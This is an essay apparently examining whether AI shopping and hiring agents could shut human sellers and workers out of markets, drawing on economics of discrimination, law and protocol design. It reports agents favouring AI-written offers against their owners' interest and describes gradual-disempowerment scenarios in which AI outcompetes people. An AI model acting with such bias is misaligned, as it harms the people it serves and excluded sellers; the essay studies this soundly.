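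Few shoppers who saw the button used it. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) gives a conversion rate below 1%, compared with 3% to 4% in the industry. OpenAI then let merchants use their own checkouts and focused on helping people find products. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) lists difficulties including signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate and handling baskets with several items. The expense and effort of this work slowed a channel whose owners wanted more sellers and included some of the best-resourced companies in the industry.

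A change in default settings did more than the invitation to join. In the same month, Shopify told its merchants it would switch on a ChatGPT sales channel for their stores unless they changed the setting, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). A potter with a Shopify store could become visible to ChatGPT's users without writing any code, while a much larger business with a hand-built website could not. For small firms, the choice of platform may therefore matter more than their size or technical skill. The change helps shops that already sell online but not repairers who take work only by phone, and no one appears to have counted how many small service businesses an agent can reach.

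Protocols carried only 20% of agents' orders on Forter's network in late November. The largest share of its sales that a store without a protocol could lose is roughly:

share at risk = share of purchases made by agents × share of those that go through a protocol

If agents made 1% of purchases and protocols still carried 20% of agents' orders, a store that didn't support the protocols would risk 0.2% of its sales. If agents made half of all purchases, it would risk 10%, and if protocols also carried 80% of agents' orders, it would risk 40%. This calculation overstates the loss, since some buyers whose agents couldn't reach the store would go there themselves. It also assumes that the store's customers use agents as often as other stores' customers do.

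### Networks for agents only

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, keeps people out on purpose, unlike the cases so far, which do so by accident. AI agents write the posts and comments there, and people may only read them.

A rule that lets people read posts but only agents write them does a seller no harm while the agents discuss philosophy or their owners' habits. It would matter if agents began to trade advice about whom to hire. If several agents posted that a certain repairer overcharges, the repairer could read the claim but not answer it. Other agents might accept the claim even if it were false, since Soffer and colleagues found that language models follow a wrong majority more often when its members are AIs. The repairer's best option would be to send an agent to object.

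Such a network also has to tell agents from people. Websites have long used puzzles that people can solve and programs are supposed to fail. A site for agents could do the reverse, for example by requiring the sum of 200 numbers within two seconds. Nobody typing by hand could pass, but passing would only show that software sent the answer. A person could have a program solve the puzzle and then post a message they wrote themselves.

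The test therefore separates people who have software from people who don't. Of the four sellers, it would stop the unaided repairer and admit the firm with an agent, although people run both businesses. The repairer who uses a language model for adverts might also pass, with a little help setting it up. Such speed tests combine the pace barrier with a cost barrier, because any seller who pays for an agent gets in.

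### Closed to agents, open to people

Some businesses bar agents instead. Amazon's store was closed to other companies' shopping agents when it joined UCP's technical council in April 2026. *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join The Universal Commerce Protocol* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reported speculation that Amazon might open its store to them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol lets a seller accept or decline orders from each agent. A store might decline an agent's orders to fight fraud, or because it would rather have shoppers browse its pages and see its advertising.

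For the buyer, the effect is the same as with the phone-only repairer. The agent compares the offers it can reach and may recommend one of them as the best when a better one is out of its reach. Unlike the repairer, Amazon can let agents in when it decides that it gains from them, and meanwhile many people will go to its site without one.

Other services let agents reach people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lists people whom AI agents can hire for errands and other physical work. The AI seller in the repair example could look there for a technician. The website receives agents' requests and passes them on, roughly as Shopify does for shops, so people who sign up don't need to run their own software.

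Being reachable in this way doesn't put people on equal terms with AI sellers. A technician who gets every job from an AI seller still does the repairs but no longer sets the price or deals with the customer.

### Keeping a route open for people

The simplest remedy is for agents to use the channels that businesses already have. Most agent orders on Forter's network came through ordinary web pages, so agents can already order from a shop with a normal website. Phone calls are possible too. In 2025, Google began offering US users an AI that calls local businesses to ask about prices and availability. An agent with that ability could book the phone-only repairer today, though the search would be slower and there would be occasional misunderstandings.

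Protocols could also require such a route. UCP already requires sellers to give the buyer a page where a person can finish the order. A matching rule would require buyers' agents to accept a seller's phone number or email address as a valid way to take orders. The Agent Card has optional fields for links to the provider's website and documentation but none for a phone number or opening hours, though adding one would be a small change. Lane found that some companies already publish cards just to describe what they offer, without intending to use A2A for the conversation.

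Simple files spread more easily than live services. The audit on veda.ng found no Agent Cards on its 28 large sites, but 12 to 14 of them had a file named llms.txt, a plain text page that explains a website to language models. The file needs no running agent and poses little security risk. A similar file for a local business could list its services, hourly rate, service area and phone number. A trade association or a town could write these files for local businesses, so repairers wouldn't have to pay a platform for them.

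A contact entry is of little use if the buyer's agent has moved on before anyone answers. A2A could add a task state showing that the seller's staff are considering the request and when they expect to reply. The buyer's agent would then know that silence until that time is normal. Whether it waits should depend on its owner's situation. Someone with water on the kitchen floor will reasonably take the first competent repairer, while someone with a washing machine that is noisy when it spins can wait a day to save 20 dollars.

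Trust is harder to establish. Version 1.0 of A2A lets firms sign their agent cards so that a buyer's agent can check who published them. A phone number has no such signature, and a careful agent may avoid it for that reason alone. A licensing office or an established directory could vouch for a repairer's number and sign the entry for them.

The people who would benefit have little say in the standards. UCP's food group consists of Block, DoorDash, Google, Toast and Uber Eats, and its lodging group includes Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott. Several of these companies earn money as intermediaries for small restaurants and hotels, so a free way to bypass them may not be a priority. In April 2026, UCP decided to add two elected seats to its governing council, and an association of small businesses could try to win one.

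An agent could tell its owner whom it left out, even without a protocol change. Along with its recommendation, it might list three nearby repairers who take bookings only by phone, with their numbers. The owner could then call them or decide that the repair isn't worth the trouble.

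## Could people be shut out without anyone intending it?

A buyer's agent can miss the phone-only repairer although nobody wants that result. The buyer wants a working washing machine, the model's developer wants satisfied users and the protocol's designers want secure payments. The argument that people in general could lose jobs and customers this way has four premises:

1. Agents make a large share of the choices that affect people's livelihoods.
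2. Agents favor AI-written offers or AI counterparts beyond their merit, or can deal only with sellers who use a protocol.
3. People and human-run firms can't cheaply acquire what agents favor or require.
4. Competition, better design and law do not correct this.

If all four premises hold, people lose access even though nobody chose that. Each premise can be partly true, and may hold in one market but not in another.

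### Two scenarios

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways people could be shut out without anyone intending it. In the one they call conservative, AI remains a tool. Firms and institutions use models to sort large numbers of applications and proposals, and the models favor those written with the best AI. People who want to sell their work must then pay for access to that AI, which the paper calls a "gate tax," or lose out. Laurito and colleagues consider the tax unfair even to those who can afford it, because it only protects them from a defect in the model.

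Each seller can gain by paying the tax, yet all end up worse off when everyone pays it. Suppose two equally good repairers compete for bookings worth $1,000 a year in profit. Agents pick an AI-written advert over a human-written one 60% of the time, and an AI writer costs $50 a year. The table shows what a repairer earns.

| The repairer's choice | If the rival writes without AI | If the rival pays for AI |
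|---|---|---|
| Write without AI | $500 | $400 |
| Pay for AI | $550 | $450 |

Each repairer does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and each earns $450 instead of the $500 they would earn if neither did. The tax also hurts small sellers more. If the two repairers competed for bookings worth less than $500 in total, the extra tenth of the bookings would bring in less than the $50 fee.

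In a scenario that Laurito and colleagues call speculative, firms that AI runs, or that build their business around a private model, may keep the best writing models to themselves. If their agents favor text that outsiders can't produce, the firms will gradually deal mostly with each other. The AI seller in the repair example would buy its spare parts, insurance and advertising from other AI firms. A human supplier would rarely win an order, and couldn't buy access to the models because nobody would be selling it.

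### How much agents decide

Agents still make only a small share of purchases. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described an economy in which people guide most activity and automated systems handle a few tasks, such as product recommendations, trading and logistics. They expect competition to change this. A firm that checks every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. AI can also be copied for the price of computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions only for people. Once firms expect to automate a task, they have less reason to train anyone to do it, so the human alternative gets worse.

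None of these pressures requires a bias toward AI. They do suggest that agents' share of decisions will grow, though not how quickly.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision. These would test the premise better than web traffic does, but researchers would have to decide what counts as a decision. Suppose a model cuts 500 applicants to 20, and a recruiter interviews them and hires one. A count of final decisions would credit the hire to the recruiter, although the model made 480 of the 499 rejections. If rejections were counted too, agents could dominate hiring long before they dominate shopping.

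### How a mild preference adds up

Even a mild preference can matter if a person has to pass several selections. A preference rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of the AI-written offer. If p is the preference rate and n the number of independent selections, the odds multiply:

odds after n selections = (p ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ

Suppose a freelancing site receives 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written applications from equally qualified people. A search ranking, a shortlist and a final choice each keep 60% of the AI-written applications that remain and 40% of the human-written ones.

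| Stage | AI-written | Human-written | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After the ranking | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After the shortlist | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| After the final choice | 216 | 64 | 77% |

The final odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1.

Real selections are rarely independent. If the same model reads the same application three times, it may repeat its decision. In that case, the human-written applications that pass the ranking are the ones whose style the model favors, and they face no further penalty. The next table shows how the result depends on the assumption of independence.

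| How the three selections are related | AI-written share at the end |
|---|---|
| Later selections repeat the first verdict | 60% |
| Half of the later verdicts repeat the first and half are independent | 66% |
| All three use the same score and raise the pass mark | 69% |
| All three are independent | 77% |
| Early success helps later, so the rate rises from 60% to 65% to 70% | 87% |

The 69% figure assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both groups and that 280 applications survive, as in the independent case. The last row could apply if early wins bring reviews that count in later selections. Laurito and colleagues also expect disadvantages to accumulate, for example because people who lose work find it harder to raise capital. But once screeners saw a CV, differences between cover letters mattered much less, so a final choice based on past work might add no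 bias.

Repeated verdicts do less harm than independent ones within one application process, but more across many. Suppose ten employers each reject 60% of applicants who write without AI. If the verdicts are independent, only 0.6% of those applicants will be rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same model and it always gives the same verdict, 60% will be. Being shut out means being rejected everywhere, so the number of different models employers use may matter more than how biased each one is.

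### Can people buy what agents favor?

One objection is that AI writing tools are cheap, and many chatbots have free versions. A repairer can have an advert rewritten in a few minutes and use it for years. If only the writing mattered, the repairer's gate tax would be close to zero.

A single advert by a capable model should work with most agents. The repairer would need more than one if every agent preferred text by its own model, but Żatuchin found no detectable advantage for a model's own text in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, and the résumé studies did not find a consistent one either.

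A seller who uses a free, weaker model might still lose to one who pays for a better model, since agents favored GPT-4's product descriptions much more than GPT-3.5's. Falling prices wouldn't remove the pressure to pay, because a seller's success would depend on how its model compares with its rivals' models. Xion and Nejdl cite studies in which search systems also preferred AI-generated images and videos, so sellers might feel pressure to replace a real photo of their workshop with a generated one.

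Sellers also face barriers other than money. They have to know that wording matters to agents and check that the model added no false promises, which is why Laurito and colleagues mention social and cultural barriers. But a repairer who writes in a second language may benefit from using AI to write, even when the customers are human.

The objection also changes who loses. The repairer who uses AI is still a person, who owns the business and keeps the profit. If agents respond only to prose, the losers are people who can't or won't use AI, rather than humans in general. Laurito and colleagues describe discrimination against humans as a class, but their conservative scenario supports only the narrower claim.

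The claim that agents shut out humans as such holds only if agents favor a trait that no person can acquire. Having a private writing model would be one such trait. Being an AI would be another if agents preferred AI counterparts, but that preference was weak in newer models that had good records to go by. A person can get speed and protocol access by hiring an agent, which costs more than rewriting an advert, and is then in the same position as a firm with an agent.

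### Would competition correct it?

In Becker's theory, competition drives out companies whose bias raises their costs. For example, a company whose purchasing agent pays extra for AI-written quotes would have higher costs than its rivals. Biased companies can survive where competition is weak, according to a summary by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 1999).

*Market Competition and Discrimination* supports this prediction with an experiment in Bangladesh. Professional rice buyers rated samples that researchers had randomly paired with farmers' names from the ethnic majority or a minority. Buyers gave both groups the same quality ratings. Local buyers, who face little competition, offered 2.7% less for rice with a minority name, while wholesalers in a competitive market offered the same for both. A second experiment and a survey found no difference in taste for discrimination between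 the two kinds of buyers, so *Market Competition and Discrimination* attributes the difference in offers to competition.

People can also avoid biased choosers. Becker predicted that Black workers would move toward workplaces with less discrimination, which would reduce the harm, according to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*. Comparing US states, Charles and Guryan (2007) found in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination* that Black workers' relative wages were lower where the marginal white person was more prejudiced, but that the views of the most prejudiced people made no difference. Their relative wages were also lower where a larger share of the population was Black, as the theory predicts.

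The same logic would apply to repairers. If unaided repairers do 20% of all repairs and unbiased buyers book 30%, the repairers can find enough work without any biased agent. If unbiased buyers book only 10%, the repairers must get half their work from biased agents, and the discount those agents demand will tend to set the price for everyone. One extremely biased agent therefore does little damage in a market where buyers' biases vary.

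#### When bias costs the buyer nothing

Becker's mechanism works only if bias is costly. When two offers are equally good and have the same price, as in the experiments with identical products, favoring one costs nothing, so unbiased rivals gain no advantage.

This reply shows that a bias could last, but not that it would do much harm. If an agent prefers AI sellers only when offers are tied, a human repairer can win by charging one dollar less. The harm becomes large only if something amplifies the bias. Economists have found that this can happen in markets with friction, where it takes time, money or luck for buyers and sellers to find each other.

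*Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers* (Lang, Manove and Dickens, 2005) models a labor market in which employers post wages and each worker applies for one job. Employers can't set different wages by race. If Black and white workers apply for the same job, the employer picks a white one, even if all are equally productive and the employer wouldn't pay a higher wage to get a white worker. Black workers therefore avoid jobs that attract white applicants. In equilibrium, the two groups work for different firms, and Black workers earn less.

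Their formulas can be applied to a market where buyers' agents post repair jobs at fixed prices and break ties in favor of AI sellers. Let v be what a repair is worth to the buyer, and r the average number of AI applicants for each job that AI sellers apply for:

pay for jobs that attract AI sellers = v × r ÷ (eʳ − 1)

pay for jobs that attract only people = v × e⁻ʳ

If v is $100 and r is 1, the jobs that attract AI sellers pay $58 and the others pay $37. People get 77% of the jobs they apply for, compared with 63% for AI sellers, because fewer sellers compete for the lower-paying jobs. But people earn an average of $28 per application, almost a quarter less than the $37 AI sellers earn, even though the bias only breaks ties.

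In the model, white workers also earn less than they would without discrimination, and employers' profits are higher. In the repair market, both kinds of sellers would lose and buyers would gain, so buyers as a group would have no financial reason to end the bias.

Lang and colleagues show that the segregated outcome disappears if workers' suitability varies smoothly from job to job, which rules out exact ties between applicants, and both groups have the same average suitability and the same spread. A small difference in the averages or a real dislike of one group can bring it back. The limit of one application per worker also matters. A seller who can apply for many jobs at once has less reason to avoid those with strong competition, though a person can prepare only a limited number of quotes a day.

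The number of ties depends on how finely an agent grades offers. In an example by Lang and colleagues, each applicant is either a good or a bad match, with equal probability, and employers break ties in favor of white applicants. A white applicant then beats a Black one 75% of the time. If there are g equally likely grades, the general formula is:

preference rate = 1/2 + 1/(2g)

With ten grades, the rate falls to 55%. An agent could therefore have a preference rate of 75% without ever rejecting a better offer. A developer could remove this kind of bias, without making the buyer worse off, by having the agent break ties at random.

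#### Other reasons bias can last

Åsa Rosén reached similar conclusions with models in which firms and workers search for each other. In *An equilibrium search-matching model of discrimination* (Rosen, 1992), employers know too little about applicants when hiring, and discrimination is the only stable outcome even though nobody is prejudiced. The group discriminated against earns less, stays unemployed longer and has to meet stricter requirements. In *Search, Bargaining, and Employer Discrimination*, Rosén (2003) found that firms with some bias can earn the highest profits because they pay less to the workers they discriminate against. In that case, new competitors and takeovers do not remove the wage gap.

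These effects could be large. Murali and Yang's *Macroeconomics of Racial Disparities* (2025) uses a model of this type to estimate that discriminatory hiring accounts for 57% of the gap in unemployment between Black and white workers in the United States and 48% of the gap in average wages. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions and concern prejudiced employers. A language model's bias toward certain prose may be weaker than such prejudice or easier to change.

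Bias can also change who deals with whom. In *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, Rubin and O’Connor (2018) simulated pairs of people dividing 10 points earned by working together. Each partner demands 4, 5 or 6, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. When one group already demanded 6 from the other and got it, networks became completely segregated. People who get 4 points from outsiders and 5 from their own group have good reason to stay with their group. Segregation was only partial when the demands and the network developed together.

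Rubin and O'Connor also found that a small group can end up with worse terms simply because it is small. Suppose a minority member has two majority partners whose demands are random at first. The minority member's best response is to demand 4 in five of the nine possible cases and 6 in only one. A majority member with a single minority partner is equally likely to do best with 4, 5 or 6. In a market where most counterparts are agents, people who bargain for themselves could be that minority. But the model assumes that everyone can see who belongs to which group, so a seller who doesn't reveal whether software or a person is bargaining would escape the effect.

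Agents also differ from biased customers in a way that helps people. According to *Discrimination, Taste For*, customers who dislike a group may be content to pay more to avoid it, and market competition doesn't penalize them as it does biased firms. But an agent's owner gets no satisfaction from overpaying an AI seller, and would probably want the agent changed after noticing. Owners may not notice, though. In Anthropic's market, the owners of weaker agents seemed unaware that they had got worse deals.

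Developers are better placed to notice the bias, and they could reduce it by breaking ties at random, giving agents fact sheets instead of adverts, or changing the training data. But their incentives are mixed. A developer that sells both a shopping agent and a writing assistant earns money from the gate tax, which is what sellers pay for AI writing help so that agents don't pass them over. Buyers will not complain about a bias that costs them nothing, and the sellers who lose are not the developer's customers.

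### What "unintended" means

Here, "unintended" means that nobody has the exclusion of people as a goal, though some may foresee it. US employment law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which means using a rule that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group, without a good enough business reason. In the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a company required a high school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black than white workers and had not been shown to predict job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that a lack of bad intent did not excuse them.

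Telling an agent to avoid human sellers would resemble disparate treatment. Requiring sellers to have a protocol profile would resemble disparate impact, because the rule mentions only software but burdens people who lack it. A model's preference for AI-written text is harder to classify, because nobody wrote a rule, yet the model's choices follow a marker of who wrote the text. Laurito and colleagues say they study a defect in the model making the choice, which comes before any disparate impact.

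The law can define intent narrowly. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for government jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not intentional discrimination against women, because lawmakers had not adopted the rule in order to harm them, even if they knew that it would. Similarly, a company that read the research on AI–AI bias and kept its résumé screener could know that the screener was excluding people without intending, in this legal sense, to exclude them.

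A test based on effects would catch more. US agency guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. A screener that keeps 60% of AI-written applications and 40% of human-written ones would fail, because the ratio is two thirds. A screener that chooses between one AI-written and one human-written application at a time would fail if it preferred either kind more than about 56% of the time.

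### Does any law protect humans as a class?

That test applies only to groups the law protects. Anti-discrimination laws in the United States and the EU cover traits such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. They don't cover being human, and until recently there was no reason to, because every applicant was human.

Someone who writes without AI might still have a claim of indirect discrimination. If such applicants are more often older, disabled or from particular countries, a screener that rejects them could have a disparate impact on a protected group, though the applicant would need data to show this. In the United States, an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not change the statutes under which workers can sue.

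The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to protecting people because they are human. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting as an example. Where the regulation allows such decisions, it often gives the person a right to human review. A rejected job applicant could use this rule more easily than a repairer whom a household's AI agent never considered.

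Laws that require shops to accept cash offer a different model, because they protect a way of paying rather than a group of people. A shop that accepts only cards may just want shorter lines, but it excludes customers without a bank account. Massachusetts has barred shops from discriminating against cash buyers since 1978, and New Jersey, Philadelphia and New York City passed similar laws in 2019 and 2020. New York City lets a shop refuse cash if it has a machine that loads cash onto a prepaid card without a fee.

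A law for agents could likewise require large marketplaces to keep a route open for sellers without software, or to provide a free service that turns phone calls and emails into the protocol's format. But the comparison has limits:

- Cash laws bind sellers that serve the public. In the repair example the exclusion starts with buyers, whom the law usually leaves free to choose. A duty would fit marketplaces, employers and government purchasers better than households.
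- Cash laws generally exempt online and phone sales, which is where agents do most of their buying.
- A shop that must accept cash has to complete the sale. An agent that must consider a repairer can still choose someone else, so an access law would address protocol barriers but not a preference for machine prose.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, who worked on the experiments with Laurito, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper argues that people could lose their place in the economy to AI that is better or cheaper, which could happen even if agents had no bias.

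Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI replaces that work, the systems depend less on people, who also have less money and influence with which to steer them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could, like one funded by oil, have less need to respond to its citizens.

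In the milder outcome they describe, people remain well off but have less and less say. In the more extreme one, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and some can no longer afford necessities. Neither outcome requires AI systems to conspire or seek power.

This reasoning supports the premise that the law will not correct exclusion, because shut-out sellers would lose the money and influence to change it. It also explains why fixing one system may strain another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their income, those people depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

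The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI income has to go to someone. Even if people earn no wages, some will own the companies and computers, and governments can tax what AI systems earn, so the likely result is extreme wealth for a few people rather than a loss of power for everyone. The notes also argue that the most convincing versions of the scenario need either misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want, or a small group that gains too much power. A slow decline would also give people time to respond, with help from AI.

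This objection weakens the broad argument more than the argument about exclusion. The AI repair seller has an owner, so its profits go to a person, but repairers who don't use AI still lose their customers. An agent that pays more for an AI-written offer is also misaligned in a small way, because its owner didn't ask for that. The point about time to respond is stronger, since a bias in shopping agents is much easier to measure and fix than a general loss of influence.

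Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the scenario for leaving out opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, while he expects conflict, organized resistance and sudden changes of direction. The cash laws fit his account, since lawmakers passed them in response to shops that had stopped taking cash. But public reactions can also speed up exclusion. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If repairers came to believe that agents never choose people, some would stop advertising, and agents would find fewer of them.

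### Markets made of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, ask how separate a market of trading agents will be from the ordinary economy. They call such a market permeable if trade and shocks pass easily between the two, and they expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident. That is almost the opposite of AI firms trading mainly with each other. But they add that some separation could arise by itself if people and AI systems find it hard to do business together.

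People's choices can lead to an outcome that nobody chose. Permeability depends on what everyone does, so no single company or buyer controls it. Each shop that adopts an automated checkout has its own reasons, but together the shops determine whether a phone-only repairer can still find customers. Changing the result takes coordination, which is hard to arrange.

Tomašev and colleagues worry mostly about too much permeability between agent markets and the rest of the economy. Automated trading is thought to have played a large part in the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices, and a similar failure among agents could spread to the wider economy. They also expect agents to bargain faster and faster, which would favor owners of the best agents. If bargaining became fast enough, a person without an agent could not take part.

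One remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose borrows from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or priority in a queue. The aim is that nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. The researchers acknowledge that better agents might still bid more cleverly with the same budget. They also acknowledge that people without agents would need some additional mechanism, but they don't specify one.

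Their proposals for containing a crash could also keep people out. Registration, credentials and a separate currency would make the agent economy safer, but the phone-only repairer has none of them. A limit on speed would avoid this conflict. If a marketplace collected offers and matched them once an hour, a crash would spread more slowly, and a repairer would have time to answer between jobs.
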